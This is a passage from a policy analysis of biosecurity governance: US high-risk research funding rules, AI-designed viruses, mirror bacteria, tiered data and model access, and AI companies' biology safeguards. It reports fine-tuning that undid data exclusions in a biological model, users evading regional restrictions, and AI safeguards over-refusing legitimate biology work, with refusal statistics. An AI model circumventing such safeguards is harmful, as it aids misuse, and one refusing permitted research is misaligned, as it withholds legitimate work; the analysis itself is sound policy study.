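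4. If work already under way may have crossed the line, the scientist must stop and report it within 24 hours.

A scientist or university that fails to recognise and report such work can lose federal funding and be ineligible to receive more for up to five years. The review body can also audit up to a quarter of the cases in which scientists said their work was not covered.

Jay Bhattacharya, the NIH director, presents the new body as a solution to the problem of agencies reviewing their own work. It is an improvement, but its independence is limited. The funding agencies set it up, government officials sit on it alongside outside experts, and it advises the agency, which still makes the decision.

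The new system was not fully working by early December 2026. The review body was due in October. Guidance for universities was due in mid-November, although another passage in the same policy gives agencies 180 days, or until January 2027. The Executive Office of the President must also clear every agency's plan. No final NIH guidance appears to be public yet. Under NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), projects the agency flagged in 2025 stay paused until both the guidance and the review body exist. So the United States has had a broad suspension for well over a year without the process meant to separate dangerous projects from harmless ones.

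The policy also has a limited reach. Universities with federal life-science funding must report privately funded work that might qualify, but they don't have to stop it. The policy only encourages companies without federal money to set up equivalent oversight. Stopping all such research would take a new law from Congress.

### Accidents, recipes and training data

Supporters of restriction usually point first to laboratory accidents. SARS infected laboratory workers in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing in 2003 and 2004, after the main outbreak had ended. In 2014 an American government laboratory accidentally contaminated a sample of relatively mild flu with H5N1 and sent it out. Containment normally keeps such mistakes small, but if researchers have made a pathogen spread more easily between people, a single mistake could start a pandemic. Some people think COVID-19 began with a laboratory accident,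 while others think the evidence points to infected animals. Experts can make recommendations without settling that question, because other pathogens have certainly escaped from laboratories.

Another concern is publication. The campaign group Biosafety Now argues in *More ASM propaganda* that journals are teaching hostile states to make weapons at American taxpayers' expense. The piece is combative, but openness does have this drawback. Anyone can read a paper that explains what makes a virus more transmissible, and its authors can't take it back. It is harder to say how much a state with its own virologists would gain from it.

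AI makes publication riskier because a general-purpose model can explain a difficult paper to someone who couldn't have followed it alone, and a biological model can learn from the data behind it. Pappas reports in *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses* that Doni Bloomfield, a law professor at Fordham University, and colleagues want to restrict AI developers' access to data on transmissibility, virulence, immune evasion and resistance to treatment. Gain-of-function experiments produce such data. A government that restricted the existing data would undermine that restriction if it also paid laboratories to publish more.

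This argument is weaker for knowledge that is already public, because a ban imposed now can't remove the ferret papers from the literature or from models already trained on them. The argument is strongest for experiments whose results would be new, so a funder should ask what a project would add to what an attacker or a model can already find.

### Why estimates of the danger differ so much

In 2014 Lipsitch and Inglesby tried to estimate how many deaths to expect for each year that one laboratory works on enhanced flu viruses. Fouchier replied with a far lower estimate of the risk. The disagreement is easier to follow with a simplified version of the calculation:

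expected deaths per laboratory-year = chance that a worker is infected × chance that the infection starts a pandemic × deaths in the pandemic

The numbers below are invented to show the arithmetic and are neither side's estimates.

| | Worker infected in a year | Infection starts a pandemic | Deaths in the pandemic | Expected deaths per laboratory-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical laboratory, severe virus | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 10 million | 1,000 |
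| Extra precautions, milder virus | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 0.001 |

Each input in the second row is a hundred times lower than the one above it. Someone could defend each change, because better equipment prevents infections, vaccination and quarantine stop an infected worker from passing the virus on, and a virus adapted to ferrets may do less harm in people. Together, the three changes reduce the estimate a millionfold, from 1,000 deaths a year to one death every thousand years.

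Lipsitch and Inglesby used the accident record of high-containment laboratories in general, while Fouchier thought the Rotterdam laboratory should be judged by its own precautions and virus. The general record includes laboratories with worse equipment and training, but a single laboratory has not been running long enough for a clean record to be much evidence about very rare accidents.

The very low figures also come from multiplying the effects of several precautions, which is valid only if the precautions fail independently. One error can defeat several at once. For example, people who believe they are handling a mild flu strain have no reason to take the extra steps they would take for H5N1. The general record is the better starting point for a rule that has to cover every laboratory, and a laboratory that claims to be a thousand times safer should have to show why.

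Even a perfect estimate of the expected deaths from doing the research would not settle whether to restrict it, because the estimate would leave out the deaths that the research might prevent.

### What virologists fear losing

Virologists and microbiologists argue that the rules stop the wrong work, but they rarely argue against all oversight. After the first grant suspensions, the American Society for Microbiology wrote to NIH on behalf of 40 organisations (ASM, 2025). It described dozens of halted grants, some for research long regarded as essential to public health, and warned that the United States would lose treatments and diagnostic tests.

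Details of the paused projects support the complaint. *Science* reported on them in 2026, and the Chinese site 虎嗅网 carries a translation, *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). About half of the 40 projects still suspended involved tuberculosis, which experts don't usually consider a likely cause of a dangerous outbreak because it spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it. Reviewers may have flagged so many tuberculosis projects because resistance to treatment is on the government's list of outcomes, but scientists also need to study resistance to develop better drugs. Other suspended projects examined the antibodies people make against deadly viruses and did not use the pathogens directly.

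NIH flagged these projects under the 2025 order, before the final policy existed, and the new review body may release many of them. If it does, those projects will have been delayed, as critics warned, but not permanently lost, as they also predicted. Some laboratories may still have had to let staff go in the meantime.

Restrictions could also weaken disease surveillance. NIH revived a network for studying emerging diseases in October 2026 but barred it from looking for new viruses in wildlife. Researchers consider the restriction at odds with the network's purpose, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions* (2026). The ban has some justification because collecting unknown viruses carries its own risk of infection, but it could leave health agencies unaware of the next animal virus until people start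 to catch it.

People on both sides also object that the policy is vague. ASM (2026) calls the line between "dangerous" and "potential dangerous" research ambiguous. Lipsitch, who wants strict controls, is quoted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* as saying that the policy's implementation could range from "too permissive to too restrictive". Gronvall, who had been hopeful about the 2024 rules, thinks the new policy is meant to discourage infectious disease research in general. ASPR, the federal health-preparedness agency, describes the policy as "a single, clear standard" in *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*.

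The critics have the stronger argument. Under the policy, scientists must judge in advance whether an experiment has a "substantial risk" of a bad outcome, in which case it is banned, or "could potentially" have one, in which case it goes to review. As Gronvall points out, scientists often do an experiment because they don't know how it will come out. Because the penalty for a wrong judgment is a five-year funding ban, cautious university lawyers will tell them to study something else. The government could fix much of this by adding worked examples to its guidance, showing which experiments are banned, which need review and which can go ahead without it.

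Opponents also argue that a ban moves the work elsewhere. Laboratories in other countries can continue with their own money, perhaps under weaker safety rules, and American officials lose the influence that grants gave them. The policy withholds federal money from countries and institutions on a list of concern, and requires other foreign laboratories to meet American-level safety standards to get funding. In an interview for CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Allen Segal, ASM's chief strategy officer, called this a step towards getting the rest of the world to meet American standards. But the requirement affects only laboratories that want American funding. Within the United States, Segal would rather spend money on safer facilities and training than prohibit research. The argument that bans move research abroad is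 plausible, but neither side seems to have good data on how much has moved because of past restrictions.

### Viruses designed by AI

Almost all of these rules are based on the idea that the danger begins with an experiment, but AI can now design a new virus before anyone enters a laboratory.

The leading example comes from Stanford University and the Arc Institute. King, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, used two models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, which learn patterns in DNA much as a chatbot learns patterns in text. They started from ΦX174, a virus that infects only the bacterium *E. coli*. They made DNA for nearly 300 of the proposed genomes, and 16 produced working viruses. A mixture of the new viruses quickly overcame bacteria that had become resistant to ΦX174, while a comparable mixture of natural relatives failed. Doctors might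 eventually use viruses like these against infections that antibiotics no longer cure.

News reports from September 2025 and August 2026 cover the same research, although they have made it look like two breakthroughs. The team released a preliminary version, *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, in 2025, and *Science* published the final paper eleven months later. The team was the first to use generative AI to write complete genomes that worked, but other scientists had built viruses from synthetic DNA long before, including ΦX174 itself. The team had also already used Evo for smaller systems of a few genes.

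The designs are more than 90% similar to known viruses, according to Pappas. Oliver Crook, a protein chemist at Oxford, told Zimmer (2026) that they rely on the same underlying biology as natural viruses, though some multiplied faster than ΦX174. Nobody has shown that the method would work as well for other groups of viruses.

The researchers chose a harmless strain of *E. coli* and a virus that scientists had studied for decades, and they kept viruses that infect people, animals, plants and fungi out of the training data. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security called these precautions commendable, especially since the team had no official guidance to follow. Hanke and Inglesby warned in a commentary in *Science* that further training could partly undo the exclusion of those viruses, and that nobody yet knows how easily, as reported in Scientific American's *AI just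 created a virus not found in nature*.

Experts reacted differently depending on whether they were considering this experiment or the next one. Patrick Cai, a synthetic biologist at the University of Manchester, called it an important milestone, and Crook saw possible uses in medicine. Testbiotech's *AI-designed viruses created for the first time* (2025), from a German group critical of genetic engineering, was more hostile and raised serious questions about health and the environment. Bloomfield, whose position lies between these views, would be "very cautious" about moving on to viruses that infect more complex life and doesn't think scientists should do so without safeguards. Inglesby and Hanke want new oversight from NIH and international bodies such as the World Health Organization.

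Tessa Alexanian, of the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, told Pappas that policymakers fear holding up useful research. Filippa Lentzos of King's College London said governments already regulate laboratories, genetic modification and dangerous pathogens, and that the hard part is connecting those rules to digital design. Allison Berke of RAND said lawmakers seem to be waiting for a "shocking demonstration" before they act. If so, they will write the rules only after the capability exists.

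The July 2026 policy begins to make the connection Lentzos describes. It doesn't ban purely computational work, including designing new biological agents, unless the work involves an "entity of concern". (This means listed countries, institutions and people, although the New York Times took it to include dangerous viruses such as smallpox.) The restrictions begin when a scientist proposes to physically make a design that meets either definition. The White House will also convene a group to monitor developments in AI and biology, but Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the policy does not ban the use of AI in hazardous projects.

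There is a reasonable case for drawing the line there. A design on a computer can't infect anyone, most designs don't work (only about one in 18 of the genomes the Stanford team built did), and a ban on computation would also cover much ordinary medical research. The weakness is that a dangerous design can be copied and sent anywhere. By the time a scientist asks for money to build it, someone without a grant may already have the file. A funding rule wouldn't restrain that person, so stopping them depends on controls on data, models and DNA orders.

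The policy is also awkward to apply to AI-designed viruses once they are physically made. It defines a biological agent to include anything that can cause disease in a "living organism". Read literally, that includes a virus that attacks *E. coli*, and changing what a virus infects is one of the seven outcomes. The Stanford experiment falls outside the policy because it doesn't meet the second condition, since a virus of harmless bacteria is very unlikely to cause serious damage to society. Reviewers will find that judgement much harder for a design with no close natural relative, which is why Hanke asked, "What is the risk of what I've never seen before?"

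### Mirror bacteria

Scientists have tried to settle whether to restrict research on mirror bacteria before anyone can make one. Many of the molecules of life come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves, and living things consistently use one form of each. Natural proteins, for example, are built from left-handed components. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Immune systems and the natural predators of bacteria recognise molecules partly by their shape, so they might fail to stop it, and it could in theory threaten people, animals and plants.

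Writing in *Science* in December 2024, 38 scientists urged researchers not to create mirror bacteria unless strong evidence emerged that the bacteria would be safe. Some of the 38 had been working towards mirror cells. The group estimated that creating mirror bacteria was at least a decade away, but that was before much of the recent progress in AI. The scientists did not oppose work on individual mirror molecules, which might be useful as drugs and which chemists can make without a living mirror cell.

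Scientists would give up less by not creating mirror bacteria than by restricting flu research. No laboratory has a mirror bacterium, no vaccine programme depends on one, and no published recipe needs withdrawing. Mirror bacteria are also much easier to define precisely than "dangerous gain-of-function research". The July 2026 policy partly adopted this restriction by listing the creation of mirror organisms as an example of making an agent more harmful. Like the rest of the policy, the ban applies to federal funding and does not cover design on a computer.

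Some scientists think a ban on mirror-cell research is premature, and no government has yet passed a law against the research, according to the *Science* report that 虎嗅网 translated. Deciding where a ban should begin is hard because many steps towards a mirror cell are useful in their own right, but banning only the last step would leave the world close to making one. Still, if scientists can't agree on restraint when the potential harm is so large and they would lose so little, they are unlikely to agree on it for research that careers and medicines already depend on.

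### More laboratories and more accidents

In GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, published in August 2026, Bhuvana Sudarshan and Rebecca Hersman argue that policymakers should pay more attention to people who could cause harm by accident. Most of the debate about AI concerns people who want to do harm, but AI also lets more people attempt more ambitious biology and do it faster. Even if each experiment is as safe as before, more experiments mean more accidents.

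Sudarshan and Hersman are especially concerned about what they call gray zone actors, such as poorly funded laboratories, hobbyists and newcomers who lack the training or equipment to work safely. These people might mean no harm but still handle dangerous material at the edge of the normal rules or outside them. A funding ban would not affect groups that never apply for funding. Better biosafety would also help against some attackers, because tracking materials and checking who enters a laboratory make theft harder and also reduce accidents.

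They make four immediate recommendations:

- Make proof of good biosafety a condition of access to the AI models with the most dangerous biological capabilities.
- Set up a central register of accidents and near misses in work that uses AI.
- Get insurers, grant-makers and investors to take safety standards into account.
- Write containment standards for self-driving laboratories, where software plans experiments and robots carry them out, including conditions under which the work must stop for human review.

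The argument depends on how AI affects the accident rate as well as the number of experiments. If the number of laboratories doubled and robots halved the chance of infection in each, the expected number of infections would stay the same. Automation could plausibly reduce the risk that much in a well-run company, because workers outside the room can't inhale the pathogen. It is less likely to do so for hobbyists. Lipsitch, Inglesby and Fouchier could not agree on the accident rate. Better records would narrow the range of estimates, and that alone would make the register worth having.

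NIH has proposed some of the necessary groundwork in an August 2026 draft that would replace its guidelines for research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material. The new version would also cover natural pathogens and toxins that could harm people. Institutions would have to report any incident in the two highest levels of containment and any confirmed or possible infection acquired in a laboratory (NIH, 2026). NIH took comments until October 19. Virologists who oppose the funding ban have less reason to oppose this draft, because it would make experiments safer without forbidding them. But it would apply only to institutions that NIH supports, so it would miss many gray zone actors. Reaching them would depend on the businesses they deal with, including insurers, investors and the companies that sell them access to AI.

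## Deciding who may use sensitive data and advanced tools

Governments and developers can also control access to existing data and AI tools at three points. They can restrict the data used to train biological AI models. They can withhold a trained model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, which people need to run or alter it on their own computers. Companies that sell general-purpose models can also limit the most advanced biological help to people they have vetted. Controls on data come earliest and could make the others less necessary, because a model that hasn't learned anything dangerous is safer to release.

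### Which data to restrict

Researchers from Johns Hopkins, Stanford, Oxford and several other universities published the best-known proposal for limiting data in *Science* in February 2026. They would leave nearly all biological data open but restrict new data that links a virus's genes to its traits, such as how easily it spreads or how well it evades immunity. Public databases already hold the genetic sequences of many viruses, but a sequence alone is a poor guide to how a virus will behave in people. Scientists learn that by experiment, and a model trained on enough of their results might learn to predict the effects of changes that nobody has tried.

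Jassi Pannu of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told Axios (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026) that the concern was specialised models trained on DNA, not off-the-shelf versions of ChatGPT and Claude. Pannu thinks legitimate researchers should have the data but objects to posting it online where nobody can track who downloads it.

Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, several of whom also wrote the *Science* article, describe the scheme in more detail in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026). They sort data into five Biosecurity Data Levels according to what an AI model could learn from it. The name is similar to that of laboratory biosafety levels, but the two scales don't correspond.

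| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | Anyone |
| 1 | What the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex life generally look like | Users who accept managed access, with logs and download limits |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause pandemics in animals infect new hosts, survive in the environment or escape detection | Users with an accredited identity |
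| 3 | What makes viruses that infect people spread, cause disease, evade immunity or resist treatment | Users with approval for a particular use |
| 4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses worse than the known natural forms | Users who have also passed screening in advance |

At levels 3 and 4, scientists would work in a trusted research environment. They would send their code to the data instead of downloading the data. The code would run on isolated computers, and someone would check the results before releasing them. A model trained on the most hazardous data would also have to stay in that environment. Researchers in England already study health records this way through a system called OpenSAFELY. But existing systems weren't built for large AI training runs, which need far more computing power. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore want Congress to pay for a platform that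 small laboratories could share.

They would also have Congress create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write rules that bind both private companies and laboratories with government grants. A scientist would classify a project before collecting any data, and a committee would review the decision by a guaranteed deadline. Anyone who disagreed could appeal to an independent body. The proposal includes deadlines and appeals because of problems with access to human genetic data. NIH committees can take months to decide who may see that data, and scientists have complained that some decisions are arbitrary and almost impossible to challenge.

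The proposal's wording is still vague. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise older dual-use rules for asking scientists what is "reasonably anticipated" to happen, yet define their own levels with the same phrase. They expect the Board to replace these definitions with specific virus families, types of data and quantities. A government should wait for that list before enforcing anything, or it will repeat the confusion over "dangerous" and "potential dangerous" research.

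Restrictions are also a problem during outbreaks, when health agencies and vaccine developers need to share data fastest. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. That would work only if someone had the authority to lift them within a day or two, because a committee that took several weeks would act too late to help.

Axios reports that more than 100 researchers have endorsed the framework. Bloomfield and colleagues describe the endorsement only as support for data controls in general, given at a conference for the 50th anniversary of Asilomar. Several co-authors disclose funding from Open Philanthropy, so they are not entirely new to the debate.

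### How well leaving data out works

Some developers already exclude virus data voluntarily. ESM3's developers excluded viral proteins from its training data, and Evo 2's excluded viruses that infect complex life. This made both models noticeably worse at tasks involving those viruses. Pannu told Axios that developers have no expert-backed guidance on which data matter, so they have to make their best guess.

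Excluding data is less reliable once other people have the model's weights. Some of Bloomfield's co-authors trained Evo 2 further on viruses that its makers had left out, and it became better at predicting other viruses of the same kind. Rosetta Commons' *Debating the balance between model openness and biosecurity guardrails*, a June 2026 summary of a *Nature* feature, says researchers have easily restored missing abilities with public data and used general-purpose AI agents to get around exclusions. Hanke and Inglesby were right to worry that further training could undo this safeguard. Making a working virus still takes much more than better computer predictions, but developers shouldn't treat exclusion as a reason to skip other precautions.

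The proposal in *Science* would not have prevented any of this, since it applies only to newly created data. It would help most if models turn out to depend more on measurements of a virus's traits than on genetic sequences. There is some reason to think they do. Rosetta Commons reports that the US National Academies found a shortage of good data connecting pathogens' genes to traits such as virulence. In *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), the National Academies also expect biological AI to keep relying on large datasets. If dangerous capabilities require data that hardly exists yet, governments still have time to decide who gets access to it.

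However, some models already predict how well a virus will do from sequences alone. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that they would have to revise their levels if models can learn enough from sequences. Developers could test this by training the same model with and without a particular dataset and comparing the results. Such comparisons would be a better basis for regulation than expert intuition.

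Restricting data can also hinder defensive research. Vaccine designers need to know how a virus escapes immunity, which an attacker might also want to know. This is a reason to control access to such data rather than keep it secret, and controlled access can sometimes make data easier to use. Judd (2026), in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, a memo for the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, complains that American biological data is scattered across systems that don't work together, and proposes managed access as part of the solution. Laboratories might cooperate more willingly if registering gave them cleaner data.

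### Whether to release the weights

After training a biological model, a developer must decide whether to let people download its weights. Many scientists believe it should. Other researchers can then check published results, find errors and adapt the model to new problems. Scientists in poorly funded institutions can study local diseases without paying for a subscription or asking a foreign company for permission.

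Many scientists think biological AI helps defenders more than attackers because the same tools can design antitoxins, diagnostic tests and treatments, according to Rosetta Commons, a network of laboratories that develops protein-design software. They also argue that a design may not produce a working agent. In laboratory tests of AI-redesigned proteins, simple proteins often kept their function but enzymes did not. Members of Rosetta Commons build such tools, so they know the obstacles well but would also bear much of the burden of new restrictions.

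The main argument against releasing a model's weights is that nobody can undo it. In *Beyond the Binary*, a report for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) explain that people can copy and share the weights indefinitely and remove any safeguards the developer built in. Users can also weaken the safeguards by accident while adapting a model for something harmless. Licence terms don't help much either. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open models, but people in China allegedly used them that way regardless. The report is about general-purpose models, but a biological model is just as hard to recall.

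A model can also turn out to be more capable than its developer knew. Evo 2 was already openly available when the Stanford team showed that viruses designed with Evo models could work. If a similar experiment had revealed a dangerous capability, the developers could have done nothing about the copies already in use.

These arguments are stronger for some models than for others. Openly releasing a tool that predicts whether two proteins will bind brings large benefits and very little risk. For a model trained to predict what makes a dangerous virus worse, the difficulty of turning a design into a working biological agent is a weak reason for release, because that step may become easier and released weights can't be withdrawn. Many defenders could use such a model under supervision without downloading it, and the developer could still release the weights later.

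### Options between open and closed

The most detailed plan for intermediate access is *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), written for NTI after interviews with developers, funders and other specialists. It bases the required checks on how dangerous a tool could be and whether users download it or only send it requests over the internet. The checks are lighter for hosted access because a developer that runs the model on its own servers can watch for unusual use, keep safeguards in place and close an account.

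| Risk | Example | Who may download the full model | Who may use a hosted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | Predicts whether proteins will interact | Anyone | Anyone |
| Low | Broad model of proteins or genomes, with no laboratory validation | Identifiable users with a legitimate affiliation | Anyone |
| Medium | Redesigns a virus that doctors use in gene therapy | Those users, if they also have a reason to need the tool | Identifiable users with a legitimate affiliation |
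| High | Trained on the genomes of dangerous pathogens and validated with new experiments | Those users, if they also have a specific project that requires it | Identifiable users with a reason to need the tool |

Companies already use versions of this approach, partly to protect their commercial interests. Google DeepMind lets anyone use its protein-structure model AlphaFold 3 online but gives the weights only to people with academic or other non-commercial affiliations. EvolutionaryScale hosts ESM3 and has openly released a smaller version for academic research. A developer can also publish its code without its weights, so reviewers can examine the method but anyone who wants to run the model must pay to train it.

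Carter and Butchello argue that hosting can widen access. A scientist without powerful computers or the skill to run a model gains little from downloading it, but may need only a web browser to use a hosted tool. This weakens the claim that restrictions necessarily hurt poorer institutions. Unlike a downloaded model, though, a hosted tool helps these institutions only while its host stays in business, keeps prices low and accepts users from their countries.

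The plan would also burden academic laboratories, which would have to pay for servers and check applicants even after the student who built the tool has left. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a commentary by a University of Virginia academic who sits on promotion committees, adds that universities reward scientists for publishing open code and weights. A scientist who carefully restricts a model gets little credit, and many journals and funders insist on open release. Carter and Butchello want funders to provide cheap or free hosting, which would deal with the expense. Changing what counts towards promotion will probably take longer, but funders could speed it up by treating managed release as equal to open release when they award grants.

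Developers will also disagree about a tool's level. Carter and Butchello cite a broad biological model without laboratory validation as an example of low risk, whereas *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* describes one broad protein model as a serious danger. Proper assessment requires people who understand both weapons programmes and software, and few laboratories employ any. If each developer grades its own tools, the most careful developers will impose the most restrictions and lose users to the others.

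The effectiveness of limits on biological models also depends on the limits on general-purpose ones. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI companies, warns that general-purpose systems may increasingly be able to reproduce some of what a restricted biological tool does. A government that restricted only the specialised tools would inconvenience biologists without stopping a determined user.

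### How trusted access would work

Andrew Weber, who oversaw nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes at the Pentagon under President Obama, wants companies to let only trusted researchers use AI tools capable of advanced biological research. Volz reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that Weber called for this after reviewing Anthropic's September 2026 report on the misuse of its models. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion, and Bettelheim and Owens quote it as saying that protecting such content "will necessarily require account and institutional signals to verify user legitimacy", along with keeping enough data to spot misuse.

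Anthropic treats verification as a necessary condition for offering advanced biological help, but doesn't promise that verified access will be safe. People sometimes overstate this as a claim that trusted access is the only safe way to offer such help.

A full scheme, combining Carter and Butchello's checks with the appeal rights that Bloomfield and colleagues propose for data, would work roughly like this:

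1. The applicant proves who they are, with an institutional email address for modest access and a video call or government identification for more.
2. The provider confirms that the institution exists and does relevant work, and that the applicant belongs to the scientific community. Publications and conference records help here.
3. The applicant explains what they need the tool for. For the most sensitive tools, the provider checks the grant or speaks to a colleague who knows the project.
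4. The provider keeps records of use, and looks again at anyone whose requests don't fit the stated purpose.
5. An applicant who is refused, or a user who loses access, gets reasons and can appeal to someone who didn't make the decision.

Approved users need not have access to everything. *BioTIER* (2026), which describes a set of questions for testing whether models refuse the right requests, proposes that companies release some dual-use content to verified scientists under institutional oversight. Companies would withhold the most dangerous content from nearly everyone and also remove it from training data.

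OpenAI runs several such schemes. In April 2026 it began offering GPT-Rosalind, a life-science research model, to selected business customers that have strong security and do legitimate research to improve human health, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). A separate programme gives vetted organisations more biological help from OpenAI's ordinary models. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks applicants to verify their identity and affiliation and to describe a purpose that fits their institution's mission. It also asks them to confirm that they have controls against misuse by their staff, with a named person in charge, and commits them to reporting suspected misuse within 24 hours.

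Those terms cover the first four steps reasonably well. But they let OpenAI suspend a customer "in its sole discretion" and include no appeal procedure. A company needs to be able to cut off a suspicious account immediately, but it could still offer a prompt review afterwards.

Anthropic sells one underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable is available to the public with strong biology safeguards, and Claude Mythos, with fewer safeguards, goes to vetted organisations. The company has worked with the US government to develop an access programme for life scientists and, according to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, has enrolled its first participants. When it released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, Anthropic said it expected to open enrolment for scientists soon.

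Both companies also present access as a way to strengthen defence. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* argues that advanced AI should give a real advantage to those who prevent, detect and respond to biological threats. This is the best reason to prefer trusted access to a blanket refusal, because a company that blocks everyone takes help away from vaccine developers but doesn't stop a state from using its own models.

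### What refusals cost scientists

OpenAI and Anthropic both say that their safeguards get in the way of legitimate work. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges "high friction for some researchers". When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it called the model's safeguards "stricter than would be ideal" and warned that they would sometimes catch harmless requests.

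Fable usually passes a flagged question to a less capable model rather than simply refusing it, and the user sees a notice. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an update in August reduced these switches by about 85% in the company's own tests. The company expected the improvement to be most noticeable on everyday questions, such as interpreting lab results, understanding symptoms or learning biology.

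Professional biologists gained less, because Anthropic says Fable will keep blocking professional biology and drug-development queries, and that researchers in biology and chemistry will be limited to its Opus models for now. The company said this while offering scientists 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions. Physicists who take up the offer can use Fable, the company's strongest public model, for their research.

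*Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), a guide by IntuitionLabs, a consultancy for life-science companies, collects figures on Anthropic's safeguards from Anthropic and others. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic estimated that its safeguards wrongly intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. After the August update, switches of all kinds, including those for cybersecurity, fell by about 67% on Anthropic's consumer site but by only 7% on its platform for software developers. In a test using BioTIER's hazardous questions, Anthropic's safeguards refused 94.2%. The guide doesn't give the refusal rate for harmless questions, which is the figure biologists need.

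An average across all users can also hide a serious problem for a small group. Suppose, hypothetically, that biologists account for 20 of every 1,000 sessions, and that the safeguards interrupt all of their sessions but nobody else's. The overall rate would be 2%, well below 5%, but the model would be useless to biologists. It is also unclear whether Anthropic counts a deliberate block on professional research as a mistake.

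No company appears to have published its refusal rate for working biologists or how long applicants for trusted access wait for a decision. Detailed public accounts from scientists whose projects were blocked also seem scarce. Companies have admitted that the problem exists, but their admissions don't show how much research it has delayed. Governments could fill this gap cheaply by requiring companies to report both figures as a condition of any official role in an access programme.

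Delays matter most when a scientist can't get the same help from a colleague or an older model. Refusals will therefore probably do more harm as models improve, so it is worth fixing the application process now, while relatively few projects depend on it. Deadlines for decisions and an independent appeal would help, and Bloomfield and colleagues have already worked out how to provide both for access to data.

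### Scientists in the wrong country

Some researchers can't apply for access at all. When Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide in July 2026, it limited Mythos 5 to approved American organisations and trusted partners, according to ERP Today's *Anthropic’s Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules*. OpenAI's special access programme is for selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company. A public health laboratory in a country where new diseases often emerge may have as good a reason to use these models as a university in Boston, but a much smaller chance of getting them.

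Weber says Russia, China and North Korea "continue to develop prohibited biological weapons", and therefore considers excluding some users essential. The State Department has not made that finding about China. If a state does have a weapons programme, companies have good reason not to help its scientists, and can't easily tell which of them are involved.

Blocking a whole country works best against people who don't try to evade the block. Anthropic found that scientists in its 2026 misuse cases had got around its regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their work. An ordinary university researcher is less likely to do this than someone backed by a state. Country limits can still make access slower and less reliable for a weapons programme, but they shouldn't be the main safeguard. A company could reduce the harm to honest scientists by letting institutions in most countries apply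 individually.

The checks themselves can exclude people in less obvious ways. Carter and Butchello's interviewees warned that tests of legitimacy favour people at established, wealthy institutions over those at newer ones, particularly in the Global South. They wanted a person, not just software, to judge unusual applications. One pointed out that some scientists may not want to identify themselves because their research interests could make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation. Scientists abroad might also struggle to take part if the US government ran the platform. An international body could perhaps do the checking instead, although none has offered to.

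### What credentials can't show

Even a perfectly accurate identity check can't show what someone intends to do. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told the New York Times that the company didn't know whether one scientist's virus research was meant to produce a weapon. It could tell that the work was intended for a military research institute, and banned the account as a precaution. Military institutes in many countries do legitimate vaccine research, so the company may have blocked useful work.

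A state can also give its weapons scientists real credentials, such as a university post, respectable publications and a grant for a plausible project. Such a scientist might do better in Carter and Butchello's checks than an honest but unpublished researcher at a new company. Insiders who turn against their employers pose the same problem.

Supporters of trusted access can reply that it is useful even if it can't reveal a user's intentions. It keeps out people who have no credentials, and in Righetti's model most of the people who become able to make a virus with AI's help come from outside professional biology. It also gives a company the user's name, institution and stated purpose to compare with the user's later requests. OpenAI's rules on insider threats also involve the user's employer, which has something to lose if a member of staff misuses the account.

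But the limits have to cover the right models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says none of its biological misuse cases involved Fable or Mythos. The users had turned to the company's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which are easier to get. Anthropic told the New York Times that its evaluations last year had found its older models unable to give meaningful help with dangerous biological research, which is why it restricted the newer ones more tightly. That division is sensible if the evaluations are right. But Opus models are improving too, and each new one will need testing before the company decides that anyone may use it for biology.

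## Deciding what to require of AI developers

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google largely decide for themselves which biology tests to run on their new models and what results would lead them to restrict a model. Governments could make some of these decisions instead, or at least check them. Experts who want that disagree about how far governments should go, and their opponents doubt that the rules would cover the right models.

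### What companies already do

In 2023, seven companies promised the White House they would test their systems for biosecurity and other major risks, partly with independent experts. The journalists O'Brien and Miller pointed out that the promises didn't specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account.

The leading companies have since written more detailed frameworks. Each lists dangerous capabilities, describes how the company will test for them, and commits it to stronger safeguards once a model's capabilities reach a certain level. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), explains why OpenAI and Anthropic both switched on stronger biological safeguards in 2025.

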